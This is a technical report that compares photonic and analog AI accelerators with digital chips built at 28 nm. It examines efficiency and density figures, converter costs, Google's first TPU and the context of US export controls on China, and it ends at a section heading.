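# Photonic and analog AI chips against digital accelerators at 28 nm

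## What is being compared, and what does a 28 nm factory allow?

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs or trains neural networks, mostly by multiplying matrices. Nearly all accelerators in use are digital, meaning they store numbers as bits and calculate with transistors. Analog electronic accelerators add up currents or electric charges inside a memory array, and photonic accelerators do part of the multiplication with light. Both approaches have drawn more political attention since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A country without those machines can still run factories of an older generation, which the industry calls 28 nm, and some Chinese economists and executives argue that photonic chips would let it compete with much more advanced factories. Whether they are right depends partly on physics and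 partly on what a performance figure includes and which rival chip is used for comparison.

### One multiplication, three kinds of hardware

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a grid of stored numbers called weights (a matrix), then passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review of photonic computing, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) note that convolutions, linear layers and the attention scores of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) all reduce to this matrix-vector multiplication. It accounts for over 90 percent of the operations in running such networks, according to *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

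Take a layer with two inputs, 4 and 5, and two outputs. If the weights for the first output are 2 and 1, and those for the second are 0 and 3, the layer computes

2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13
0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15

This takes four multiply-accumulates (MACs). Each MAC is one multiplication and one addition, so engineers count eight operations in total. Multiplying an N×N matrix by a vector takes N² MACs but involves only N inputs and N outputs, and designers of analog and photonic chips base their argument on that difference.

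The usual digital design is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units. In a common arrangement, each unit stores one weight. For example, a unit with weight 2 receives the input 4 and passes the product, 8, to its neighbour. The neighbour has weight 1 and receives the input 5, so it adds 5 to the 8 and passes on 13. Numbers move one step per clock tick, and in a large array thousands of units work at once. Digital in-memory computing places the multipliers and adders inside or beside the memory cells, so data travels a shorter distance. Both designs give exact results.

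An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a property of a memory cell, such as its conductance (how readily it lets current through). The chip applies the inputs as voltages of 4 and 5 units. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. The currents of all cells on a shared wire add, so one wire carries 13 units and the other 15. Other designs keep the weights in SRAM, the fast on-chip memory of ordinary processors, and add charges on capacitors. Both approaches produce the sum in a single step without an adder circuit. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) must then turn the sum back into a number, which is approximate because of electrical noise and the converter's limited resolution.

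The signal path is longer in a photonic chip. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage, and a modulator imprints that voltage on a laser beam. The photonic circuit applies the weights. A photodetector then turns the light into a current, an amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and an ADC produces the final number. Passive optical parts can dim a beam but cannot brighten it, so the chip has to divide the example's weights by three, to 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 1. Ignoring losses, the detectors then register 13/3 and 5, and multiplying by three recovers 13 and 15. For negative weights, a pair of detectors subtracts one beam from another.

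The photonic circuit comes in several forms. In a microring weight bank, each input has its own wavelength, and tiny ring-shaped filters, each tuned to one wavelength, divide the light between a positive and a negative output. A photonic crossbar splits every input beam across all the outputs and has an adjustable absorber on each path. A Mach-Zehnder mesh sends the light through a cascade of tunable two-way splitters.

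The physical argument for photonic computing is that its energy use can grow more slowly with matrix size than a digital array's. In a digital array, every MAC switches transistors, so energy rises with N² for an N×N matrix. In a photonic core, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the light does the arithmetic as it passes through, so the chip spends energy mainly at its N inputs and N outputs. That holds only if keeping the weights in place takes no power. Many photonic chips hold a weight with a small electric heater, and Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues point out that this static power also grows with the square of the matrix size. Materials that keep their setting without power would avoid this, though the same researchers describe the low-loss versions as less mature.

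### What 28 nm-class means

Node names label generations of manufacturing. In October 2011, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC announced volume production at 28 nm, in several versions tuned for high performance or low power (TSMC, 2011). Two chips with the same node name can therefore differ somewhat even if they share a design. Transistors of this generation are planar, meaning current flows through a flat channel under the gate. Later generations raise the channel into a fin or wrap the gate around it.

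Lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light, determines which nodes a factory can reach. The finest layers of a 28 nm chip require immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print smaller patterns than dry machines by holding a layer of water between the lens and the wafer (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). These machines can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm by exposing the same layer repeatedly, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a news report on the Chinese tools. Single exposure stops being enough just below 28 nm. TSMC (2011) described 20 nm as the first node whose metal wiring was too fine for existing machines to print without double patterning. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which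 China cannot buy, is not used at 28 nm.

A planar 28 nm chip falls outside the US export-control definition of an "advanced-node" chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies that term to logic chips that have non-planar transistors or come from a 16/14 nm node or smaller, under its *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. A separate rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, classes logic of the 28 nm generation or older as legacy unless it uses advanced three-dimensional packaging, which is one way to join a photonic die to an electronic one. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) put new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds large AI chips. An accelerator that needs this memory faces the same obstacle whether it computes with electrons or with light.

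Even a 28 nm factory needs machines and spare parts, and those for immersion DUV have long come from the Dutch firm ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the proposed US law would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China. Chinese substitutes have only just appeared. A state-owned Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion machines in 2026, and DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says the programme is entering factory validation. The source behind the Reuters report expected further testing and placed the machines far behind ASML's. A few working machines are also some way from high-volume production, which depends on yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

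Most of this does not apply to photonic parts, because the wavelength of light sets their minimum size and finer lithography would not shrink them much. They are far larger than transistors. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow 900 square micrometres for a single microring weight and 500 for a compact crossbar cell. Designers therefore use older processes. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (Kaiser, Sunder and Jacob, 2025), for example, describes a design for a 45 nm process that combines optics and transistors on one chip. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) reports that the Chinese start-up Prinano says it can stamp optical chips onto 8-inch wafers without a DUV machine, at 90 percent lower cost. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu,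 2026) reports that it remains in dispute whether stamping gives good volumes and yields, or helps with anything other than photonic chips.

The rest of a photonic accelerator is made of transistors, whose speed, size and power depend on the node. This includes the DACs, ADCs, amplifiers, on-chip memory, control logic and the units that compute nonlinear functions. Similarly, the memory cells in analog electronic chips may gain little from a newer node, but the converters and digital logic around the array still depend on it. An actor that lost its immersion machines could go on making waveguides, but would have to make the electronics around them on an older node.

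### What the figures count

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. TOPS/W, or TOPS divided by power, measures energy efficiency. One TOPS/W equals one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, or two picojoules per MAC. TOPS/mm², or TOPS divided by chip area, measures compute density. Weight density is the number of model weights stored per square millimetre, and a chip can have high compute density but low weight density. A microring weight takes up 900 square micrometres, so about 1,100 fit on a square millimetre. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by present standards, would cover 6.3 square metres, so a photonic chip of practical size has to keep loading new weights into the same optical parts.

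Published figures disagree mostly because they cover different parts of the system. A macro figure describes the computing array alone. A system figure adds the memory, converters, lasers and control that the array needs to work. An example with an invented chip and published component values shows the gap. Suppose an 8 × 8 photonic core accepts ten billion input vectors per second and performs 64 MACs, or 128 operations, on each, for a total of 1.28 TOPS. Assume that its laser and optical parts draw 100 milliwatts. The core also needs eight DACs, eight ADCs and eight amplifiers. *Green Light* (2026), a simulation study of photonic accelerators for transformers, gives 50 milliwatts for each DAC, 30 for each ADC of the required speed and 3 for each amplifier. It also gives 223 milliwatts in total for one block of on-chip memory, a router and an input-output interface.

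| What the figure includes | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Laser and optical core | 100 mW | 12.8 TOPS/W |
| The same, with converters and amplifiers | 764 mW | 1.7 TOPS/W |
| The same, with memory, router and interface | 987 mW | 1.3 TOPS/W |

The speed is the same in every row, but the efficiency falls almost tenfold. Putting the sixteen converters on the chip also cuts compute density from 22 TOPS/mm² to 1.3, because they need 0.91 mm² while the 64 weights would take up only about 0.06 mm². Even the last row leaves out off-chip memory and the circuits that set the weights.

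A bigger core narrows the gap because the number of MACs grows faster than the number of converters. A 64-by-64 core has eight times as many converters as an 8-by-8 core but 64 times as many MACs, so the conversion energy per operation falls to an eighth. Higher precision widens the gap. In the formula that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power is proportional to its sampling rate and to 2 raised to the number of bits, so each extra bit doubles the power. Analog electronic chips also need converters, which dominate the power use of many practical designs, according to *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026).

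It also matters whether an efficiency figure was measured or projected. Natalino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware*, found some analog and photonic devices listed as a hundred to a thousand times more efficient than graphics processors (GPUs), the standard digital accelerators. They add that several of those results rest on small or partial demonstrations, or on projections. A macro figure from a model is not directly comparable with a system figure from a working chip, even if both are given in TOPS/W.

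### The claim that photonics gets round lithography

The idea that photonic chips could get China around its lithography problem is several years old. In 2020 Yichen Shen, chief executive of the photonic computing company Lightelligence, told a conference in Suzhou that photonic chips depend little on the manufacturing process, so his firm could "use 28 nm electronic chips to produce the effect of 7 nm electronic chips" (CSIS's translation). Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said in March 2023 that photonic chips would let China "change lanes and overtake", and that they had more than 1,000 times the capacity of silicon chips. Yao Yang, an economist and dean at Peking University, predicted that they would make electronic chips obsolete. The president of Sintone, a Beijing firm planning a photonic production line, made the narrower claim that China can produce photonic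 chips at home because they need no EUV machines.

Western analysts accept part of this. MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, agrees in *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* that photonic chips use larger node sizes and suit older machinery, which China has in plenty. CSIS sees at least a partial path to the leading edge, but thinks it unlikely that photonic chips will replace electronic ones soon. When Shanghai opened a photonic computing laboratory in June 2026, The Next Web wrote in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (2026) that the technology could let engineers avoid lithography bottlenecks entirely. In Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab* (2026), the laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, more cautiously cited advantages in bandwidth, latency and energy efficiency, and acknowledged "fundamental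 scientific challenges", including the lack of mature software.

Sintone's version of the claim is true but proves little, because a digital 28 nm chip doesn't need an EUV machine either. Shen's version is the one worth testing, because it specifies the electronics and the result they are supposed to match. It is also about computing with light, whereas some products sold as photonic, including one of Lightelligence's own with 28 nm electronics, use light only to carry data between electronic processors. The performance of those products is not evidence about optical arithmetic.

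Testing Shen's claim involves two comparisons that public debate tends to conflate. The first is between a photonic or analog chip with 28 nm electronics and a digital chip from the same factory. This is the comparison that matters to an actor deciding what to build, because if the digital chip wins, the actor should make digital chips, however far behind the leading edge they are. The second is between the same photonic or analog chip and a leading-edge GPU, and it helps show whether export controls still hold the actor back. A photonic or analog chip could easily outperform the 28 nm digital chip and still fall far short of the GPU.

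Published comparisons seldom fit either case. Zhu and colleagues plot photonic designs against four generations of Nvidia GPUs. They use Nvidia's peak figures for the GPUs and a mix of reported and derived values for the photonic designs, and they warn that the photonic values rest on inconsistent assumptions. Lightmatter, an American competitor of Lightelligence, has claimed to beat a 7 nm Nvidia GPU on certain tasks, but CSIS cites reports that the electronics supporting its 90 nm photonics come from a 12 nm process. A 12 nm process falls under American restrictions, and a 28 nm factory could not make those electronics.

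## How good is a digital accelerator built at 28 nm?

The best-documented digital accelerator made at 28 nm is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which entered the company's data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) measured it on Google's production workloads. The chip is old and was designed in a hurry, so a 28 nm factory could make a better one today, but few other 28 nm figures cover a complete chip running real workloads.

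### The first TPU

The TPU is a systolic array of 256 by 256 units, each of which performs one 8-bit MAC per clock tick. The clock runs at 700 MHz, which gives the peak speed:

65,536 MACs × 2 operations × 0.7 billion ticks per second = 92 TOPS

Google did not publish the die area. Jouppi and colleagues say only that the die is at most half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor, so it covers no more than 331 mm². The chip drew 40 W when busy, against a rated maximum of 75 W. From these figures follow

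92 TOPS ÷ 40 W = 2.3 TOPS/W
92 TOPS ÷ 331 mm² = 0.28 TOPS/mm²

The density is a minimum, because the die may be smaller than the area used to calculate it. The efficiency is slightly overstated, because it is the peak speed divided by the measured power. The network running during the power measurement reached 86 TOPS, or 2.15 TOPS/W. Each TPU also needs a share of a host server, which raises the power to 118 W and lowers the efficiency to 0.73 TOPS/W.

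A macro figure for the same chip, counting only the multiplying array, would be higher, at least 1.1 TOPS/mm², because the array takes up about a quarter of the die. Most of the rest of the die is memory, input-output circuits and the units that collect and process the results.

Google took the TPU from design to deployment in 15 months and left out many energy-saving features. The chip drew 28 W when idle, 70 percent of its busy power, so a 28 nm chip could exceed its 2.3 TOPS/W. Two Nvidia GPUs show how much efficiency depends on design. The K80, also built at 28 nm, reached 2.8 TOPS per die in floating-point arithmetic at 98 W, which is about one-eightieth of the TPU's efficiency. The later P40, built at 16 nm, offered 47 TOPS at 8 bits for a rated 250 W, or 0.19 TOPS/W, compared with 1.2 TOPS/W for the TPU at its rated power.

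### How far real workloads fell below the peak

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that made up 95 percent of Google's inference work (running trained networks). The average speed was 21.4 TOPS, or 23 percent of the peak. One convolutional network reached 86 TOPS and another 14.1. The other four, which made up about 90 percent of the work, reached 2.8 to 12.3.

Memory held those four back. The TPU reads weights from external memory at 34 gigabytes per second, and each 8-bit weight is one byte. The array can perform 46 trillion MACs per second, so it stays busy only if each weight serves about 1,350 MACs before the next one replaces it. Google's most heavily used type of network managed about 200 in one example, which caps the speed at

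34 billion weights per second × 200 MACs × 2 operations = 13.6 TOPS

This network's measured speed was 12.3, and faster arithmetic, electronic or optical, would have done almost nothing to raise it. In the researchers' performance model, quadrupling the clock speed barely helped the memory-limited networks, while quadrupling memory bandwidth tripled their speed. Replacing the TPU's memory with the type used on the K80 would have roughly tripled its average speed and increased its power use by about 10 W.

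A bigger array would not have helped either. Large arrays spread the overhead of analog and photonic converters over more operations, but real matrices often don't fill them. One of Google's networks used a 600-by-600 matrix. A 256-by-256 array covers it in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. A 512-by-512 array needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds. Averaged over the six networks, the larger array made the modelled TPU slightly slower.

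Later designs keep more of the array busy. Yi, Antonio and colleagues (2026), in *A 16 nm 1.60TOPS/W High Utilization DNN Accelerator*, arranged 512 MAC units in an 8 by 8 by 8 cube instead of a flat grid. Across eight networks, between 70 and 100 percent of the units were busy, with the lowest share when a language model was generating text. The chip used a 16 nm process, but the arrangement doesn't require one.

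### Where the energy of a digital MAC goes

A logic gate uses energy when it charges and discharges the capacitance of its transistors and wires. The energy is proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the supply voltage. *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) gives component values for a model of in-memory computing in a 28 nm process at 0.9 volts. Multiplying two single bits takes one gate and about 0.28 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). A full adder, which adds three bits, takes 3.4 femtojoules, and a one-bit register takes 1.7.

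An 8-bit multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It forms 64 one-bit products in eight shifted rows, and a simple version sums the rows with 56 full adders. An accumulator then adds the result to a running total. In the TPU this total is 32 bits wide, so the accumulator needs 32 adders and 32 registers.

The common digital in-memory design instead uses one accumulator for a whole column of weights. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, in which inputs enter one bit at a time and a tree of adders inside the memory sums the column's products. The estimates below apply the component values to both arrangements, assuming 128 weights per column and full switching activity.

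| Energy per MAC at 0.9 V | Separate unit, 8-bit | Separate unit, 4-bit | In memory, 8-bit | In memory, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit products | 18 fJ | 5 fJ | 18 fJ | 5 fJ |
| Adding the products | 191 fJ | 41 fJ | 242 fJ | 67 fJ |
| Accumulator | 163 fJ | 122 fJ | 7 fJ | 2 fJ |
| Total | 372 fJ | 168 fJ | 267 fJ | 74 fJ |

Halving the operand width from 8 bits to 4 cuts the number of one-bit products from 64 to 16 and the number of adders that sum them from 56 to 12. The multiplier's energy therefore falls by 78 percent, from 209 femtojoules to 45. The complete MAC saves only 55 percent because the accumulator shrinks less, from 32 bits to 24. In memory, where the accumulator matters little, the saving is 72 percent, close to the 75 percent expected if energy grows quadratically with precision, as Rojkov and colleagues describe. Wider operands slow the TPU similarly, to a quarter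 of its peak speed when both have 16 bits.

The component estimate for a separate 8-bit unit corresponds to 5.4 TOPS/W. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) cites 5 TOPS/W, or 400 femtojoules per MAC, for digital 8-bit arithmetic on a 28 nm process at 0.8 volts. The component estimate would be about 290 femtojoules per MAC at that voltage, but it omits the clock network and most of the wiring.

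A complete TPU achieves 2.3 TOPS/W, or about 870 femtojoules per MAC. Arithmetic probably accounts for a little under half of that energy, though the exact share is uncertain because the chip's supply voltage is not public. The rest goes to leakage, reading on-chip memory, moving operands and distributing the clock. A substitute that eliminated only the arithmetic energy would therefore less than double the chip's efficiency. A larger gain would also require moving less data.

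Lowering the voltage is the simplest way to save energy, but it slows the chip. The programmable digital cores on *MEGATRON* (2026), a 28 nm research chip, delivered a measured 1.84 TOPS/W at 0.90 volts and up to 3.5 TOPS/W at 0.55 volts with 4-bit operands. Yi and colleagues' 16 nm chip was most efficient at 0.6 volts and 300 MHz, but reached its highest compute density at 1.0 volts and 800 MHz. A chip's best TOPS/W and best TOPS/mm² therefore tend to occur at opposite ends of its voltage range.

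### Later chips and the effect of sparsity

Since 2022, researchers have presented many 28 nm chips for transformers at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC). The table uses a comparison from *A 28nm 0.22µJ/Token Memory-Compute-Intensity-Aware CNN-Transformer Accelerator* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and adds figures for another chip, Ayaka, from Yi and colleagues. The efficiencies are for chips rather than macros, though those from Dong and colleagues exclude the interface to external memory. All are for 8-bit operands except the first row, which is for 12-bit operands.

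| 28 nm chip | Die area | Supply voltage | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer processor (ISSCC 2022) | 6.82 mm² | 0.56–1.1 V | 1.91–27.56 |
| Digital in-memory chip (ISSCC 2022) | 6.83 mm² | 0.6–1.0 V | 20.5 |
| Digital in-memory chip (ISSCC 2023) | 3.93 mm² | 0.64–1.03 V | 1.96–25.22 |
| C-Transformer (ISSCC 2024) | 20.25 mm² | 0.7–1.1 V | 22.9–47.8 |
| Ayaka (2024) | 10.76 mm² | 0.68–1.0 V | 2.22–49.7 |
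| Dong and colleagues (ISSCC 2025) | 13.93 mm² | 0.65–1.0 V | 1.69–52.90 |

Four of the six ranges start near 2 TOPS/W, about the TPU's efficiency a decade earlier. The high figures depend largely on sparsity, which means skipping multiplications that involve zero or are unlikely to affect the result. Engineers usually count the skipped operations as done. Dong and colleagues reached 52.90 TOPS/W at 0.65 volts while skipping 80 percent of one kind of attention calculation and 90 percent of the work in the network's final stage. Lowering the voltage from 1.0 to 0.65 would by itself improve efficiency about 2.4 times. The chip's highest figure is 31 times its lowest, so at least a factor of 13 must come from other sources, mostly skipped work. *CHIMERA* (2026) lists both ends of Ayaka's range at 0.68 volts, so voltage cannot explain the difference between them.

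Skipping work saves energy, but only on networks that tolerate it. Dong and colleagues trained their networks to suit the chip and lost about one percentage point of accuracy in labeling every pixel of a street scene. Another network might tolerate much less skipping. Test conditions can also change a chip's apparent rank. The title of the ISSCC 2023 paper gives 53.8 TOPS/W, about twice the figure in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. C-Transformer, the chip whose range starts highest, runs part of its model as a spiking network, which replaces many multiplications with additions.

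Without sparsity, a somewhat newer node does not guarantee better efficiency. *CHIMERA* describes a 22 nm chip that reached 3.1 TOPS/W in measurements at 0.6 volts, while the 16 nm chip of Yi and colleagues reached 1.60 TOPS/W at the same voltage. A 28 nm design in *Enabling Efficient Hardware Acceleration of Hybrid Vision Transformer (ViT) Networks* (2025), which was never manufactured, reached 1.39 TOPS/W in simulation. About 2 TOPS/W is therefore a fair baseline for a complete 28 nm chip on dense 8-bit work, and careful low-voltage design might raise it to about 3.

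Compute density has not clearly improved either. Dong and colleagues' chip peaks at 2.45 TOPS, or 0.18 TOPS/mm², which is below the TPU's density. Ayaka reaches 0.61 TOPS/mm² with sparsity.

The newest 28 nm chips are designed for language models. *ISSCC 2026* (2026), an index of that year's conference papers, lists a processor that produces a token (a word or part of one) every 105 to 685 microseconds with models of about a billion weights. It uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together, so each weight fetched is used for several tokens. Another 28 nm chip, SoulMate, adapts a language model to its user within a power budget of 9.8 milliwatts.

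### Digital in-memory macros

Much higher figures come from the computing arrays alone. Sun and colleagues tested their model against several 28 nm designs, including two from ISSCC 2022. One reached 36.5 TOPS/W with 8-bit integers and 29.2 trillion floating-point operations per second per watt (TFLOPS/W) in BF16, a 16-bit format. A model of the arrays alone closely reproduces its energy figure, so the figure belongs with the macros, although the paper's title calls the design a processor. The test used 50 percent weight sparsity and inputs in which half the bits changed. BF16 uses only a quarter more energy per operation than 8-bit integers because it also multiplies numbers with eight significant bits, seven stored and a leading 1 that is implied. The other nine stored bits hold the sign and the exponent, and exponents need only addition.

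The second macro reached 27.38 TOPS/W with 8-bit integers, but its designers did not report the sparsity, and Sun and colleagues list no supply voltage for either design. The macro stored 1.041 megabits per square millimetre, or about 130,000 8-bit weights, which is more than a hundred times the density of the microring weights described earlier. At that density, a model with 7 billion weights would cover about 54,000 mm², or at least 160 dies the size of the TPU.

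Test conditions explain much of the efficiency gap between these macros and the TPU. The component estimate for an 8-bit in-memory MAC is 267 femtojoules, or 7.5 TOPS/W, with every gate active. If half the weights are zero and half the input bits stay the same, only about a quarter of the products change, and the estimate rises to roughly 30 TOPS/W, which is close to the published figures before any saving from a lower voltage.

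A floating-point macro presented at ISSCC 2023 reached 31.6 TFLOPS/W, also tested at 50 percent sparsity. A processor presented there ranged from 16.9 to 300 TOPS/W, but its designers did not report the sparsity. It uses approximate multipliers, so unlike most digital designs it does not give exact results. By 2026 the best figures had risen severalfold. *ISSCC 2026* lists a 28 nm digital macro at 106.85 TOPS/W and 77.68 TFLOPS/W, but the entry gives no voltage or sparsity. *D2CIM* (Chen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.3 TFLOPS/W for a macro aimed at language models.

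A system built around such a macro keeps only part of the advantage. Sun and colleagues modeled a 32-by-32 array and found that adding on-chip and external memory at least halves its energy efficiency and cuts its compute density by more than a factor of ten. Larger arrays lose less. For both results, they assumed that the weights never change, which overstates the performance of any chip too small to hold its model. An analog or photonic macro should therefore be compared with a digital macro at about 30 to 100 TOPS/W, and a complete analog or photonic system with a digital chip at about 2 to 3 TOPS/W.

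### The gap to a leading-edge GPU

Nvidia rates its B200, a recent GPU on a 4 nm-class process, at about 4,500 TOPS for dense 8-bit floating-point work and 1,000 W. The GPU has two dies of roughly 800 mm² each. The comparison below with the TPU uses rated power for both chips.

| | First TPU | B200 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 92 ÷ 75 = 1.2 TOPS/W | 4,500 ÷ 1,000 = 4.5 TOPS/W | 3.7 times |
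| Compute density | 92 ÷ 331 = 0.28 TOPS/mm² | 4,500 ÷ 1,600 = 2.8 TOPS/mm² | 10 times |

Matching the peak speed of one B200 would take 49 TPUs. Together they would have a power rating of about 3,700 W and use up to 16,000 mm² of silicon. If each TPU drew its measured 40 W, the total would be about 2,000 W, twice the B200's rating. The B200 also computes in floating point, and its rating includes the memory in its package.

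An alternative built with 28 nm electronics would thus need about four times the TPU's efficiency and ten times its density, as a complete system, to equal the B200. Digital accelerators are also still improving. 3DTested's *Inside the Instinct MI355X* reports that AMD fitted nearly twice the computing throughput of its previous GPU into the same die area.

Comparing macros with macros removes most differences in memory and packaging. *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) lists a 2 nm digital in-memory design from TSMC at 234.4 TOPS/W and 511.9 TOPS/mm². Its efficiency is 2.2 times that of the best 28 nm digital macro above. For density, the nearest counterpart is a 22 nm macro at 16.3 TOPS/mm², which *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication* (2025) cites. The 2 nm design is 31 times as dense. Number formats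 and test conditions may differ, so these ratios are rough. But as in the GPU comparison, the older node is much further behind in density than in energy efficiency, and the difference is even larger here. An alternative that saves energy but takes up more area would therefore narrow the smaller gap and widen the larger one.

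## Does analog arithmetic in SRAM save energy or area at 28 nm?

Analog and digital in-memory arrays can be made in the same factory with the same transistors and nearly the same SRAM cells, so differences in technology have little effect on a comparison between them. They differ mainly in how they add. A digital array uses a tree of adders, while an analog array uses a shared wire and an ADC. Sun and colleagues at KU Leuven modelled the energy and area of both for a 28 nm process at 0.9 volts. In their results, the digital array has higher compute density at every size, and the analog array saves energy only when it is large and well filled.

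### Converters against adder trees

In an analog array of this kind, an 8-bit weight occupies eight SRAM cells, one per bit. Each of the eight connects to a different bitline, a vertical wire shared by a column of cells. If inputs arrive two bits at a time, with each pair encoded as one of four voltages, an 8-bit input takes four cycles. In each cycle, every bitline sums the contributions of its cells, and an ADC reads the total. Digital adders then combine the readings from the eight bitlines and four cycles, weighting each by its place value.

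A column of 8-bit weights therefore needs 8 × 4 = 32 conversions, however many rows it has. With 32 rows, that is one conversion per MAC. With 1,024 rows, each conversion serves 32 MACs. The energy of one conversion in the model is

(100 fF × b + 0.001 fF × 4ᵇ) × V²

where b is the converter's resolution in bits, V is the supply voltage and fF stands for femtofarads, a unit of capacitance. Rojkov and colleagues, who reuse the formula, explain its two parts. The first covers the steps of the conversion, one per bit. The second covers thermal noise, which a converter can suppress only with larger capacitors. The noise term overtakes the other at about 10 bits, and beyond that each extra bit multiplies the energy by up to four.

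Larger arrays need finer converters. As Chen and colleagues explain, the largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows, but the typical spread of the sums grows only with its square root. Quadrupling the rows halves the share of the converter's range that the signal uses, and the converter needs one more bit to keep the same detail. The estimates below set b to 2 plus half the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows, rounded up. That gives 5 bits for 32 or 64 rows and 7 bits for 1,024 rows, so one conversion takes

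(500 + 1) × 0.81 = 406 fJ at 5 bits
(700 + 16) × 0.81 = 580 fJ at 7 bits

The other steps use less energy. Gating an input with a stored bit and charging the cell's share of the bitline each take about 0.28 femtojoules, and an 8-bit MAC requires both steps 32 times. A 2-bit DAC uses 81 femtojoules per cycle, shared across all the weights in its row. The table assumes square arrays, with as many 8-bit weights in each row as there are rows.

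| Analog energy per 8-bit MAC | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADCs | 406 fJ | 203 fJ | 18 fJ |
| Cells and bitlines | 18 fJ | 18 fJ | 18 fJ |
| DACs | 10 fJ | 5 fJ | under 1 fJ |
| Adders after the ADCs | 30 fJ | 15 fJ | 1 fJ |
| Total | 464 fJ | 241 fJ | 38 fJ |
| Digital array of the same size | 278 fJ | 271 fJ | 264 fJ |

The digital array takes one input bit per cycle, and its adder tree has about nine full adders for every weight. At 3.4 femtojoules per adder per cycle, the adders use 9 × 3.4 × 8 = 245 femtojoules over eight cycles, nearly all the energy of the MAC. A taller column needs proportionally more adders, so the digital energy per MAC hardly changes with column height.

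These totals correspond to 4.3 to 53 TOPS/W for the analog array and a little over 7 for the digital one. Sun and colleagues report 4 to 50 and about 7. In the estimate, the two are equally efficient at just under 60 rows. Sun and colleagues find digital more efficient up to 64 by 64. The table shows analog using about a tenth less energy at that size, but that difference is within the model's error.

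### What moves the crossover

Almost all of the analog array's sevenfold energy advantage in the table's last column comes from rounding the bitline totals. With inputs from 0 to 3 and 1,024 rows, a total can be any whole number from 0 to 3,072. Reading it exactly takes 12 bits, five more than in the table, and a 12-bit conversion uses about 25 times the energy of a 7-bit one. With exact conversion, the 1,024-row array would need 475 femtojoules per MAC, nearly twice the digital figure. The best array size would then be 256 rows, at which analog would use only 12 percent less energy than digital.

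Neural networks seldom need exact sums, so a designer can reasonably accept some rounding. In *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025) argue that earlier work overestimates the converter precision needed for a given accuracy. If they are right, analog arrays can save more energy than designers have assumed, at least on networks that tolerate the error.

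Two other assumptions favour analog. The first is that converters use only as much energy as the formula predicts. In Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst's *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the KU Leuven model, three of the fabricated analog chips had converters that used about four times the predicted energy. The table also assumes that every gate switches. Zeros and unchanging bits save energy in a digital adder tree, but by the formula an ADC's energy depends only on its resolution, so a column of zeros takes as much as any other.

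| Assumption | Size at which analog draws level |
|---|---|
| Rounded sums, every gate switching | just under 60 rows |
| The same, with converters at four times the energy | about 256 rows |
| Half the weights zero and half the input bits unchanged | 256 to 512 rows |
| Exact sums, every gate switching | 128 rows, but digital leads again by 512 |

An analog array can also change the terms by processing several bits per conversion. The KU Leuven arrangement needs 32 conversions per column because it handles the weights one bit at a time. Chen and colleagues describe an arrangement that splits each 8-bit weight and input into two 4-bit halves, so a column needs only four conversions. With their 512 rows and 9-bit converters, the KU Leuven formula gives

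4 conversions × 941 fJ ÷ 512 rows = 7.4 fJ per MAC

for the converters, compared with 36 femtojoules when the same array works as in the table. The rounding is much coarser, however. If both halves run from 0 to 15, the column's sum can reach 115,200, and a 9-bit converter distinguishes only 512 levels. Chen and colleagues found that this rounding dominates the output error unless special calibration reduces it.

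### How the model compares with fabricated chips

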